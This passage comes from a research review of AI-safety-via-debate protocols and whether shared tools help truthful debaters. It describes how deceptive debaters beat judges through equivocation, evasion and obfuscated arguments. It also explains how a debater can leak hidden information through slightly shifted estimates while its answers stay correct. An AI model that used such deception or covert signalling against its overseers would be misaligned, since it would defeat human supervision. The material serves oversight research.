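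Kovařík and Carey also prove a limit on the error in debates where each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature and each feature is half as important as the one before. If f can vary by at most L, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^√N, with the square root rounded down. For L = 1, that is 1/16 after 16 rounds and 1/1,024 after 100. A tool that quickly finds the most important facts should therefore help the truthful debater if a few facts settle most of the question.

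### The physics debates at OpenAI

Debaters in this model can only reveal numbers. Kovařík and Carey expected that broader claims, such as "that brown patch is the dog's ear", would help the truthful side, because debaters have to stay consistent with the claims they make. But claims in ordinary language can be vague enough for a deceiver to escape this constraint.

A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people who understood physics, in front of judges who didn't. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because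 floating ice displaces its own weight in water and then melts into that weight of water. The team avoided questions that the debaters could answer only from observation. They had trouble with one about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody could explain why.

The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then recruited smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The team set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read the debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, rather than a small statistical edge over having no debate. They also moved to quick trials, mostly among themselves, so their main findings describe how debates went wrong and are not measured rates.

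Deceptive debaters often escaped by being evasive. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The deceptive debater understood the question but asked for an explanation, then asked the honest debater a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered.

Deceptive debaters also took control of how the judge saw the problem by dividing it up in the wrong way. They then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking the framework than when they made a positive case of their own.

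The team responded by having both debaters present a case at the same time and letting each object to parts of the other's. The next round covered a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but it also made the exact wording of each claim more important, and debaters had only 250 characters to state an argument.

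### How the iceberg changed its meaning

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air pocket floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The deceptive debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over".

The water does not spill over. Air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg weighs the same as before and displaces the same amount of water. But water now fills space that used to hold air, so more of the ice sits below the surface. The deceptive debater's argument uses "displacement" in two senses.

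| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of ice and air below the waterline | No | Yes |
| Volume of ice alone below the waterline | Yes | Not necessarily |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the deceptive one could say that "displacement" referred to the ice alone. If the honest debater accepted the increase but denied that the water would spill, the deceptive one could say that it referred to the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch within the character limit did not work reliably. The judge also could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

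A shared tool might not have helped. Either debater could have run a physics simulation, and the deceptive one could have accurately reported that the volume of ice under water went up. A tool can check only one meaning of a claim at a time, and a deceiver can then use the result to support the other meaning.

### Making a debater commit

The team's solution was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which sees nothing of the later debate. The opponent can then ask the copy a question of up to 200 characters, repeat it about ten times, and choose which reply to show the judge.

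In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks copies whether "displacement" means the ice and air together or the ice alone. If the copies usually say the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually say both together, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the deceptive debater later gives a different meaning, the judge can see the contradiction. If a copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can show the judge that too, and the deceptive debater should then be unable to rely on the claim.

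The write-up gives a simpler example with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, but a deceptive debater claims there are five, including two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, the only one is 7. Cross-examination makes the debater choose a meaning before knowing which mistake the opponent will attack.

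Catching a contradiction can help even a judge who can't follow the physics. Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how far to trust a source, rather than about the question itself. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination*, argue that lawyers cross-examine witnesses mainly to defeat their testimony with such evidence. Barnes and colleagues made this kind of evidence decisive by telling judges to assume that one of the debaters was perfectly honest, so a debater who had clearly lied or misled would lose.

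Cross-examination can also bring out missing facts, though Alice still has to know enough to ask about them. She could ask a copy of Bob whether the tourists felt ill before dinner. If the copy says yes, she has her fifth fact from Bob himself, even if the search tool can't find the doctor's notes. If it says no, Bob has told a lie that she may be able to expose.

People can't save copies of themselves, so the team tried to approximate the rule. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two could go back to the earlier round, agree on the answer and replay the debate from there. The team also designed a version for pairs but had not tested it. One member of each pair would leave the room. If Alice suspected Bob of changing his story, his partner would come back, read only the earlier part of the debate and answer the same question. Alice's partner would then see both answers, and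 if she could tell which one came from Bob's partner, Alice's team would win.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the formal model, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE, the problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger. Repeated halving works for PSPACE problems because a debater can show the judge the full contents of the memory at the halfway point. NEXP covers questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. Nobody could read a proof of 2^100 lines, but a judge could check any one line against the few lines it depends on.

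Suppose Bob claims to have a proof of this size, and it is wrong. Without cross-examination, he can describe the halfway point vaguely and fill in the details later to suit whichever half Alice attacks. Cross-examination lets Alice ask for individual details from copies of Bob saved at the start. The copies don't know which half she will attack, so their usual answers amount to a single fixed proof. That proof must contain a bad step, and Alice keeps choosing the half that contains it until the judge can check the step directly. If Bob then describes the step differently, she shows the judge what his copies said.

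This result suggested that debate could support any correct answer if a person can understand each step of an argument for it, even if the whole argument is far too long to read. But the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and each knows how the other would answer. In the follow-up *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic", because a debater with limited computing power can lose to obfuscated arguments.

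The team also suspected from the beginning that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination. They thought, too, that the game might have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides chose, at least one side would want to switch. A deceptive debater wants its copies to agree with one another, but it doesn't want its opponent, another copy of the same system, to be able to predict what they will say. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners lose unless they make the same move and have no private way to agree on one. AI systems training on such a game might never settle on a strategy.

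Another concern was the instruction to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. If a judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a system that lies a little less than before may get no credit, which could make honesty hard to learn.

The follow-up also addresses selection. Under the structured rules, the honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, which did not help when all the claims were true and only their combined effect was misleading. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could dispute that question instead of a claim, and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion. This guarantees the honest debater a chance to raise the fifth fact, but the judge still has to understand why it matters.

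In August 2020, Barnes asked for outside volunteers to try to break the rules, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins. She told Filan (2021) in an interview that saved copies had made the method feel much more promising, and that many of the problems people think of first are fairly easy to fix. But she was "still not confident that it's all fine overall".

### A correct verdict with something added

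Even when cross-examination works and the right side wins, the winner may have had many ways to win. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask what else a debater can communicate by choosing among them. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The debater also has a view on whether the damage came from neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Because there is plenty of accurate evidence that the bridge is unsafe, the debater can pick the evidence that points towards poor maintenance.

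They show that a program can do the same thing while returning only correct results. The program must find any one marked item in a long list, and three quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list. A random search always returns a correct answer, but the answer's location also hints at which half has more marked items, and this hint is right three times out of four. The program can strengthen or weaken the hint by searching one half more often. A checker that tests only whether the item is marked would find nothing wrong.

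Their main result is about Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for an oracle that answers with some probability. Alice's estimate at each step only has to be close to the measured probability, so she can raise every estimate slightly if the answer to the hidden question is yes and lower it slightly if the answer is no.

If the computation is as stable as in the earlier example, with K at 1, she can shift each probability by just under 1/2,400 without risk. Against an honest opponent, her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation would give. One shift of this size reveals almost nothing about the hidden question, but over T steps the information grows at least in proportion to T times the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals a substantial share of the answer. The square appears for the same reason that a very slightly biased coin takes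 many flips to detect. With a shift of 1/2,400, T times the square reaches one after about 5.8 million steps.

This is a narrower problem than a deceiver winning the debate. The verdict remains correct, so the problem would not show up in judge accuracy or the truth advantage. The formal result also concerns how much the transcript reveals about the hidden question, and that information may be true. Holland and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how far a debater moves the judge towards a belief of its choosing, but they don't analyse that case. They do prove that even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct, a debater has some freedom over what else the judge learns.

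As a partial remedy, they propose widening cross-examination so that the opponent can also challenge Alice for leaning in the same direction over many recent steps, even if no single estimate is far enough off to fail the usual test. A window of W steps makes the test more sensitive by a factor of √W. With K at 1, a window of 256 steps catches shifts of 1/2,400, and a window of 10,000 catches shifts of 1/15,000. When the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who leans by the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time.

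The test averages errors in both directions, so it would miss shifts that alternate up and down in a prearranged pattern and cancel out. A reader who knew the pattern could still decode them. The remedy also adds work for the judge, but not for the debaters, whose work at each step stays the same. The judge previously had to test one disputed estimate against the oracle, but now has to audit every step in the window.

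## The view that the judge's own checking decides the outcome

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a check by the judge, such as verifying one disputed line or noticing that two answers conflict. The proofs assume that the judge makes no mistakes in this check, but real judges may. A third view of shared tools holds that how well the judge checks matters more than which tools the debaters have. A search result or a program's output can refute a lie completely and still not affect the verdict, because the judge misunderstands it or never looks at it.

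The most detailed evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues. Nobody in their experiments had tools, but some judges checked the debaters' claims and others didn't, so the two can be compared.

### Answer, critique, verdict

In these debates, a strong model called the proposer solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct and explains why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also ran two versions without the speeches. In one, the judge saw only the solution, and in the other, the solution and the critic's opening critique.

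The judge could read the whole problem and solution, so the debaters had no hidden evidence to reveal, unlike those in the short-story experiments. They could help only by checking the solution better than the judge would alone.

The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A solution counts as correct only if every cell is right. Nobody could run code during the debates, so a judge who wanted to know what a program would do with some input had to work through it line by line in writing. Hidden tests established afterwards whether each program was correct.

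The table shows the share of verdicts that were wrong. The last column shows the share of solutions on which the critic took the wrong side.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 19% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 30% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
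| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% | 24% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made little difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38. On macro-F1, debate beat consultancy by 14 points for the Gemini and larger Qwen pairs and by 16 for the Claude pair. For the other two pairs, the difference was about one point or less, and the experiment would probably have detected a gain of more than three to five points.

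Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. On the puzzles, when the Gemini judge saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected 11% of all solutions and wrongly approved 13%. After the proposer explained its solution, wrong rejections fell to 1%, but wrong approvals rose to 18%. A full debate kept wrong rejections near zero and cut wrong approvals to 8%.

A single critique produced nearly all of this gain. For the three pairs that gained, the judge's verdict after one critique matched its verdict after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. With the Gemini pair, one critique and a verdict cost about 13 cents a puzzle, compared with 49 cents for a full debate. Extra text from the proposer's side did not help the judge as a critique did. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant with its own solution made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pair's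 judge and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

In June 2026 the team added competition mathematics, where debate again beat consultancy. The margin was clear for two pairs and within the noise for the smaller Qwen pair. But consultancy was a weak baseline there. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after debate. For this judge, the critic only reversed the drop caused by the proposer's defence. The larger Qwen judge did improve, from 0.64 with the solution alone to 0.69 with debate.

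### What the critic must know and what the judge must do

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge treats the critique as a set of claims to check.

The table shows why the critic's ability matters. The gpt-oss critic took the wrong side on 20% of solutions, while the judge was wrong on only 17% when it saw the solution alone, so the critic could do little to improve the judge's accuracy. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Every debater was better at checking than at solving, even in the pairs that gained nothing, so this advantage isn't enough to produce a gain.

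The team had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself, for example by tracing the program on an input. The figures below cover only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
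| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They mostly summarised what each side had said and picked one. This is a warning for anyone adding tools to a debate, because a judge given more information may check less. The figures are approximate, since no person reviewed Claude's labels, but a fall from 67% to 16% is too large for borderline cases to explain.

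Two of the programming debates show the difference. In one, the problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw the program alone, it worked through the problem's sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived that minimum again and then tried an input that neither debater had used, three nodes with a total of three. The program did not reject it, even though three nodes need a total of at least five.

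In the other debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The gpt-oss critic told the judge that the program failed on 0, but misreported the output as 0. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence. Running the program once could have corrected the verdict, but only if somebody had thought to try 0 and the judge had believed the output over its own table.

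Critics also made false objections to correct programs in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, usually because they traced the code incorrectly, but did so to correct solutions in under 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues explain that a false account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples that anyone can look at. If they are right, a shared code runner might help judges spot false claims about programs, as the worked examples do for puzzles.

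The evidence for the two conditions is weak because there are only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the results don't show what would happen with a well-informed critic and a lazy judge, or the reverse.

### Telling a judge to check

The team also replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with a model as strong as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when it saw only the solution, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 with debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3, so a judge that can check solutions unaided benefits less from a critic.

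Telling judges to check programs themselves did not make up for a lack of ability. The original prompt told judges to trace an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. A judge sometimes overruled a proposer and critic who had both correctly said that a program was right. In one case it claimed that the program would write to the wrong end of a list, although the line just above prevented this. Removing the sceptical instructions raised the original judge's score from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the solution, but did not change its score with one critique. Debate's advantage over consultancy halved to 7 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure for this pair. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it began to format its verdicts badly.

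Most of the judge's invented bugs were claims about what a program does with a particular input. A code runner could have disproved them, whereas telling the judge to be more sceptical seems to have encouraged them.

### Checking the critic or copying it

The successful judges may have copied the critic instead of checking the solutions themselves. With the critic present, each judge was wrong about as often as the critic. The larger Qwen judge, for example, was wrong on 12% of solutions after a debate, and its critic was wrong on 11%, so the judge would have done slightly better by copying the critic without checking anything.

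The team has since found that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems, so some of this drop would have happened anyway. Even so, the team now thinks the judges were probably approving much of what the critic said without properly testing it. This seems at odds with the finding that the larger Qwen judge did some working of its own in nearly every correct verdict. The judge may have done that working but let the critic's conclusion guide it, as people do when they check a sum after seeing the answer.

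Copying did no harm in these experiments because the critic was trying to be right. It could agree with the proposer, and the instructions described the exercise as a "COLLABORATIVE code review" in which both sides could win. Some debate researchers therefore see the setup as a grader with extra help rather than an adversarial debate. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, instructed debaters not to concede or abandon their assigned statements.

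The objection is serious for the question of shared tools. The larger Qwen proposer was right about 74% of the time, so if its critic had to object to every solution, a judge who copied the critic would be wrong that often. Only a judge who tested the objections would do well. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side because forcing an adviser to defend an answer it knows is wrong would make consultancy look worse than it is in the comparison. But because they assigned nobody to lie, their results provide little direct evidence about the truth advantage. The critic and the judge also always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another family would have exposed.

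Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes assigned one debater to deceive, and found that a larger deceptive model often beat a smaller honest one in text-only debates about code. This led them to propose letting the models run code, but they did not test the proposal.

### Earlier debates and the tests that were wrong

Three months before the main experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results on programming tasks and on puzzles from the original ARC-AGI benchmark. There too, the debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could decide that both were right or both were wrong. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. Automated tests determined whether the programs were correct, but Elasky and Nakasako do not describe the debaters or the judge running code.

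Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked about as well as either, or better. The worst results came from programming debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers with a solution each. The judge approved 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge concluded that at least one debater must be right after seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections.

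The team later found another cause. It reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark, BigCodeBench, and flagged problems in 57% of them, mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task called for a series matching the number of days in a date range, including both end dates. There are ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved them, so the test marked two reasonable programs and a reasonable verdict as wrong. The February debates used a partly cleaned version of the benchmark, and Elasky and colleagues blame the remaining faults for the 90% figure.

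Faulty tests can't explain all of debate's poor results, because debate also did badly on the puzzles, which have a grid as the correct answer and don't use such tests. With one GPT-5-mini proposer, the judge was right 73% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. Picking the best of four draft speeches each time raised the judge's accuracy to 80% after debate and lowered it to 75% after consultancy, so the quality of the arguments also mattered.

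The faulty tests also show a limit of checking. If the debaters had been able to run the test on the date problem, a critic could have truthfully reported that a reasonable program failed. A judge who reran the test would have seen the same failure and become more confident in the wrong verdict. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the oracle's answers are true by definition, but in practice someone has to check whether the test matches the question.

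### A calculator the judge did not have

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some debaters a calculator. The debates covered 100 school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the right answers came with the problem set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without a calculator. DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one because its tool use was unreliable. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator, and nobody could run code.

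They scored each method with the Brier version of ASD, which is twice the difference shown in the last column.

| Method | ASD | Difference in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge with no help | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

The gain from debate is smaller than it looks. An unaided judge's beliefs in the two answers add up to one, so an ASD of 1.24 means it gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%. That average rose to about 85% or 86% in the simultaneous debates. GPT-4o-mini could already solve most of these problems, so the debaters had little room to help.

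Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, even though the main difference was that consultancy let the judge ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. If so, giving a judge more chances to ask questions can backfire when it has no independent way to check the replies. But some of the gap may come from the instructions, which also differed. Consultants were told that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

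We cannot tell from the results whether the calculator helped the truthful side, because they average over agents with and without one. It probably mattered little, because the wrong answers rested on conceptual mistakes, such as misreading "4 more than last time". Suppose Tom ran 10 km this week, 4 km more than last week, and the question is how far he ran altogether. The right answer is 10 + 6 = 16. Someone who thinks he ran 4 km more last week gets 10 + 14 = 24. A calculator would confirm both sums, so the judge would still have to decide which one fits the story.

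A more informative test would compare the same model with and without the calculator, on problems with arithmetical errors and on problems with conceptual ones. The calculator should help the truthful debater when the error is arithmetical, especially if the judge can use it too. When the error is conceptual, it might have no effect or make the wrong answer look more careful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues leave code execution, web search and formal verification to future work.

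### Judges with tools of their own

A judge without tools needs some rule for claims it can't check. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is told to reject any solution that cites an advanced mathematical result without proving it, since the debater may have invented the result. This rule also excludes honest solutions that cite real theorems without proving them.

The alternative is to let the judge do its own checking. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys AI judges that gather information before deciding, and finds that code execution and search are the most common tools among 34 of them. These judges mostly work without debaters, but they are still the best available evidence on what happens when the judge, the weak party in a debate, can look things up.

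Findeis and colleagues found their largest gains on hard programming problems. Without tools, every judge they tested chose a failing program by GPT-4 over a correct one more than half the time, perhaps because language models rate writing that resembles their own more highly. Running the programs corrected this bias and nearly erased the difference between weak and strong judges. A judge built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly 31% of the time without the tool and 71% with it, while a much stronger judge reached 72% with the same tool. If this carried over to debate, letting the judge run code could make up for a large gap in ability, at least where running the program answers the question.

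In mathematics, by contrast, judges who could run calculations made the correct choice only about 56% of the time on school problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. A judge with a careful prompt and no tools did better. Confirming the arithmetic may have given the judges with tools little evidence of whether the solution was based on a correct understanding of the problem.

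A judge that has a tool may also use it badly. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes the judge made on tasks they hadn't designed the tools for, such as general conversation and safety. In nine, the judge had picked the wrong tool, for example by checking the facts in an answer when the issue was whether the model should have refused. In 18, it made the same mistake with and without tools. Their fact checker splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for each, but a language model still decides whether the search results support the claim. A deceptive debater who could mislead the judge about a source might mislead this model as well.

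Training can improve how a judge uses its tools. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to write and run Python while judging. A correct verdict earned full reward only if the judge's code ran without errors and the judge ran code no more than three times; otherwise the verdict earned a tenth of the reward. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge earned full reward only if it ran no code, so it also had to learn when running code was pointless. These judges beat others that reasoned only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when choosing between two. This suggests that a judge's failure to check is partly a habit that training can change, although Xu and colleagues did not train their judges against an opponent trying to mislead them.

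*Tool-MAD* (2026) comes closer to a debate with tools but gives the judge a smaller part. One debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the web, so they don't share a tool on equal terms. They revise their answers after reading each other's, and the judge gets involved only if they don't agree. It then reads the debate, the evidence both sides retrieved, and a score for how consistent and relevant their arguments were, but runs no searches itself. This limited role may be reasonable when both debaters are trying to find the truth, as they are here, but a deceiver who persuaded its opponent would face no further check.

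None of these experiments combines an opponent trying to win with a judge that can run the disputed check. With both, the opponent could point out what to test and the judge could test it. The gpt-oss critic identified that the program failed on 0 but could not convince the judge. A judge with a code runner could have confirmed the failure, but might never have tried 0 without the critic's suggestion.

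## When no available tool can find the flaw

The gpt-oss critic lost its debate over the program that failed on 0, but it had found the failing input, and a single run would have proved the failure. A code runner is much less useful to a debater who is sure that something is wrong but doesn't know what to run. The effect of a shared tool therefore depends first on whether the tool can find the error. If it can, the truthful debater points to the error and wins. But when a tool can only check errors that somebody already suspects, the truthful debater has to guess where the error is, and a deceiver can build an argument in which almost every part the truthful debater might check is true.

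### The water pipes

During the physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that an honest debater could not always find the flaw in a false argument. They called this the long computation problem. The theory had assumed that an honest debater could find the flaw however long the argument was.

In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She was sure that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the deceptive side, she used Bernoulli's principle that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake, even though she had put the argument together herself.

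A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The team didn't want to rely on that preference, because judges would have to weigh two whole arguments about a subject they don't understand, whereas debate is meant to narrow the dispute to a small claim.

A judge who trusted a simulation of the pipes could have used it to settle the question without a debate. But it would only have confirmed what Barnes already believed, without showing which step of the Bernoulli argument was wrong.

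### An argument with a flaw nobody can locate

The team later called arguments like this "obfuscated arguments". Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that x has factors without finding them, but Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that none contains a factor. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 16, Bob could count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's totals was false. Here he knows that at least one range contains a factor, but he would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers of this kind. Whichever range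 he picks, Alice divides it again.

Different tools would change this debate in different ways.

| Shared tool | What it reports | Effect on the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Division program | Whether one chosen number divides x | Bob still has to guess which number to try |
| Primality test | That x has factors, but not where they are | Bob wins if the judge accepts the test, but he still can't name the false range |
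| Factoring program | The factors themselves | Bob names the false range and wins |

If the judge doesn't trust the primality test, Bob can offer a proof that it works. Alice can then respond with Bob's own complaint, that she doesn't know which step is wrong but one of them must be. A judge who checks a few steps at random will find no error in Bob's proof and almost certainly none in Alice's list of ranges.

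A judge could perhaps still tell these two apart, because listing ranges is a suspicious way to argue that a number is prime. The OpenAI team found this harder in physics. It built obfuscated arguments for every physics question it was studying, and they looked much like the honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps. The team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

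Logic puzzles can produce the same situation. Suppose Bob has a general argument that some string of a hundred 0s and 1s satisfies a formula, but he doesn't know the string. Alice says no such string exists and divides the possibilities into cases, starting with strings that begin with 0 and strings that begin with 1. If exactly one string works and Bob picks a case at random at each split, his chance of reaching it is 1 in 2^100. Bob wins if he has a solver that finds the string, but a program that only tests strings it is given doesn't help either debater find it.

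A solver may also run out of time. Nobody knows whether every search of this kind has a fast method (this is the P versus NP question), so there may be formulas that no solver can handle quickly.

### Eight errors and ten guesses

Barnes and colleagues also describe a counting problem in which the deceiver doesn't need to know where the errors are. The debaters can count exactly in short ranges but can only estimate in longer ones. They do know the true total for one very long range.

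Suppose this total is 80,000 and Alice claims 80,008. Bob asks her to split her figure between the two halves of the range. Her estimates for the halves are 39,990 and 40,006, which add up to 79,996, 12 short of her claim. She adds 6 to each and claims 39,996 and 40,012. Bob knows that the total is 8 too high, but his estimates are no better than hers, so he can't tell which half contains the excess. He picks one at random, and Alice splits her figure for that half in the same way.

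On average, each pick leaves half of the errors behind in the part that the debate has abandoned.

| Random picks so far | Errors expected in the remaining part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.008 |

After ten picks, the remaining part is 1/1,024 of the original range and contains fewer than 0.01 errors on average. The debaters can now count it exactly, and in more than 99% of debates the count will match Alice's figure. A judge who has learned to trust the last check will side with her.

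A tool that can count longer ranges helps Bob because he makes fewer blind picks. If it can count ranges 128 times as long, he guesses only three times, and the part he reaches contains one error on average. If it can count half the original range, he doesn't have to guess at all. A faster or more reliable tool that is limited to the same range length would make no difference, because Alice's figure for the last small range is usually true.

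### Making the accuser prove it

One way to avoid the problem is to have Alice write out every step, as doubly-efficient debate requires. But this loses the main attraction of debate, that nobody has to produce the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate still splits the argument into parts but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without choosing which one to attack.

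The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
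4. A computer draws one combination at random from Bob's estimates and works out what it implies for the claim above. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. When the claims are small enough, the judge decides whether the last one is true, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

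Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor in every round.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and that false claim has ten parts, one of which is false. She doesn't know where either flaw is. Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. In the next round he gives each part 99%, because Alice had only a one-in-ten chance of picking the false branch. If Alice says that 99% is too low and the judge checks a part, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where it is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so she breaks even on average. Saying that 99% is too high also gives her nothing on average. To gain, she would have to know something about where the flaw is that Bob's estimates leave out.

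In ordinary recursive debate, a flaw that neither debater can find helps the debater who made the argument, but here it hurts her.

### What the guarantee asks of both debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low without much more computing power than she has. How much more he may need depends on q, the number of subclaims at each step. One factor in the bound is 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

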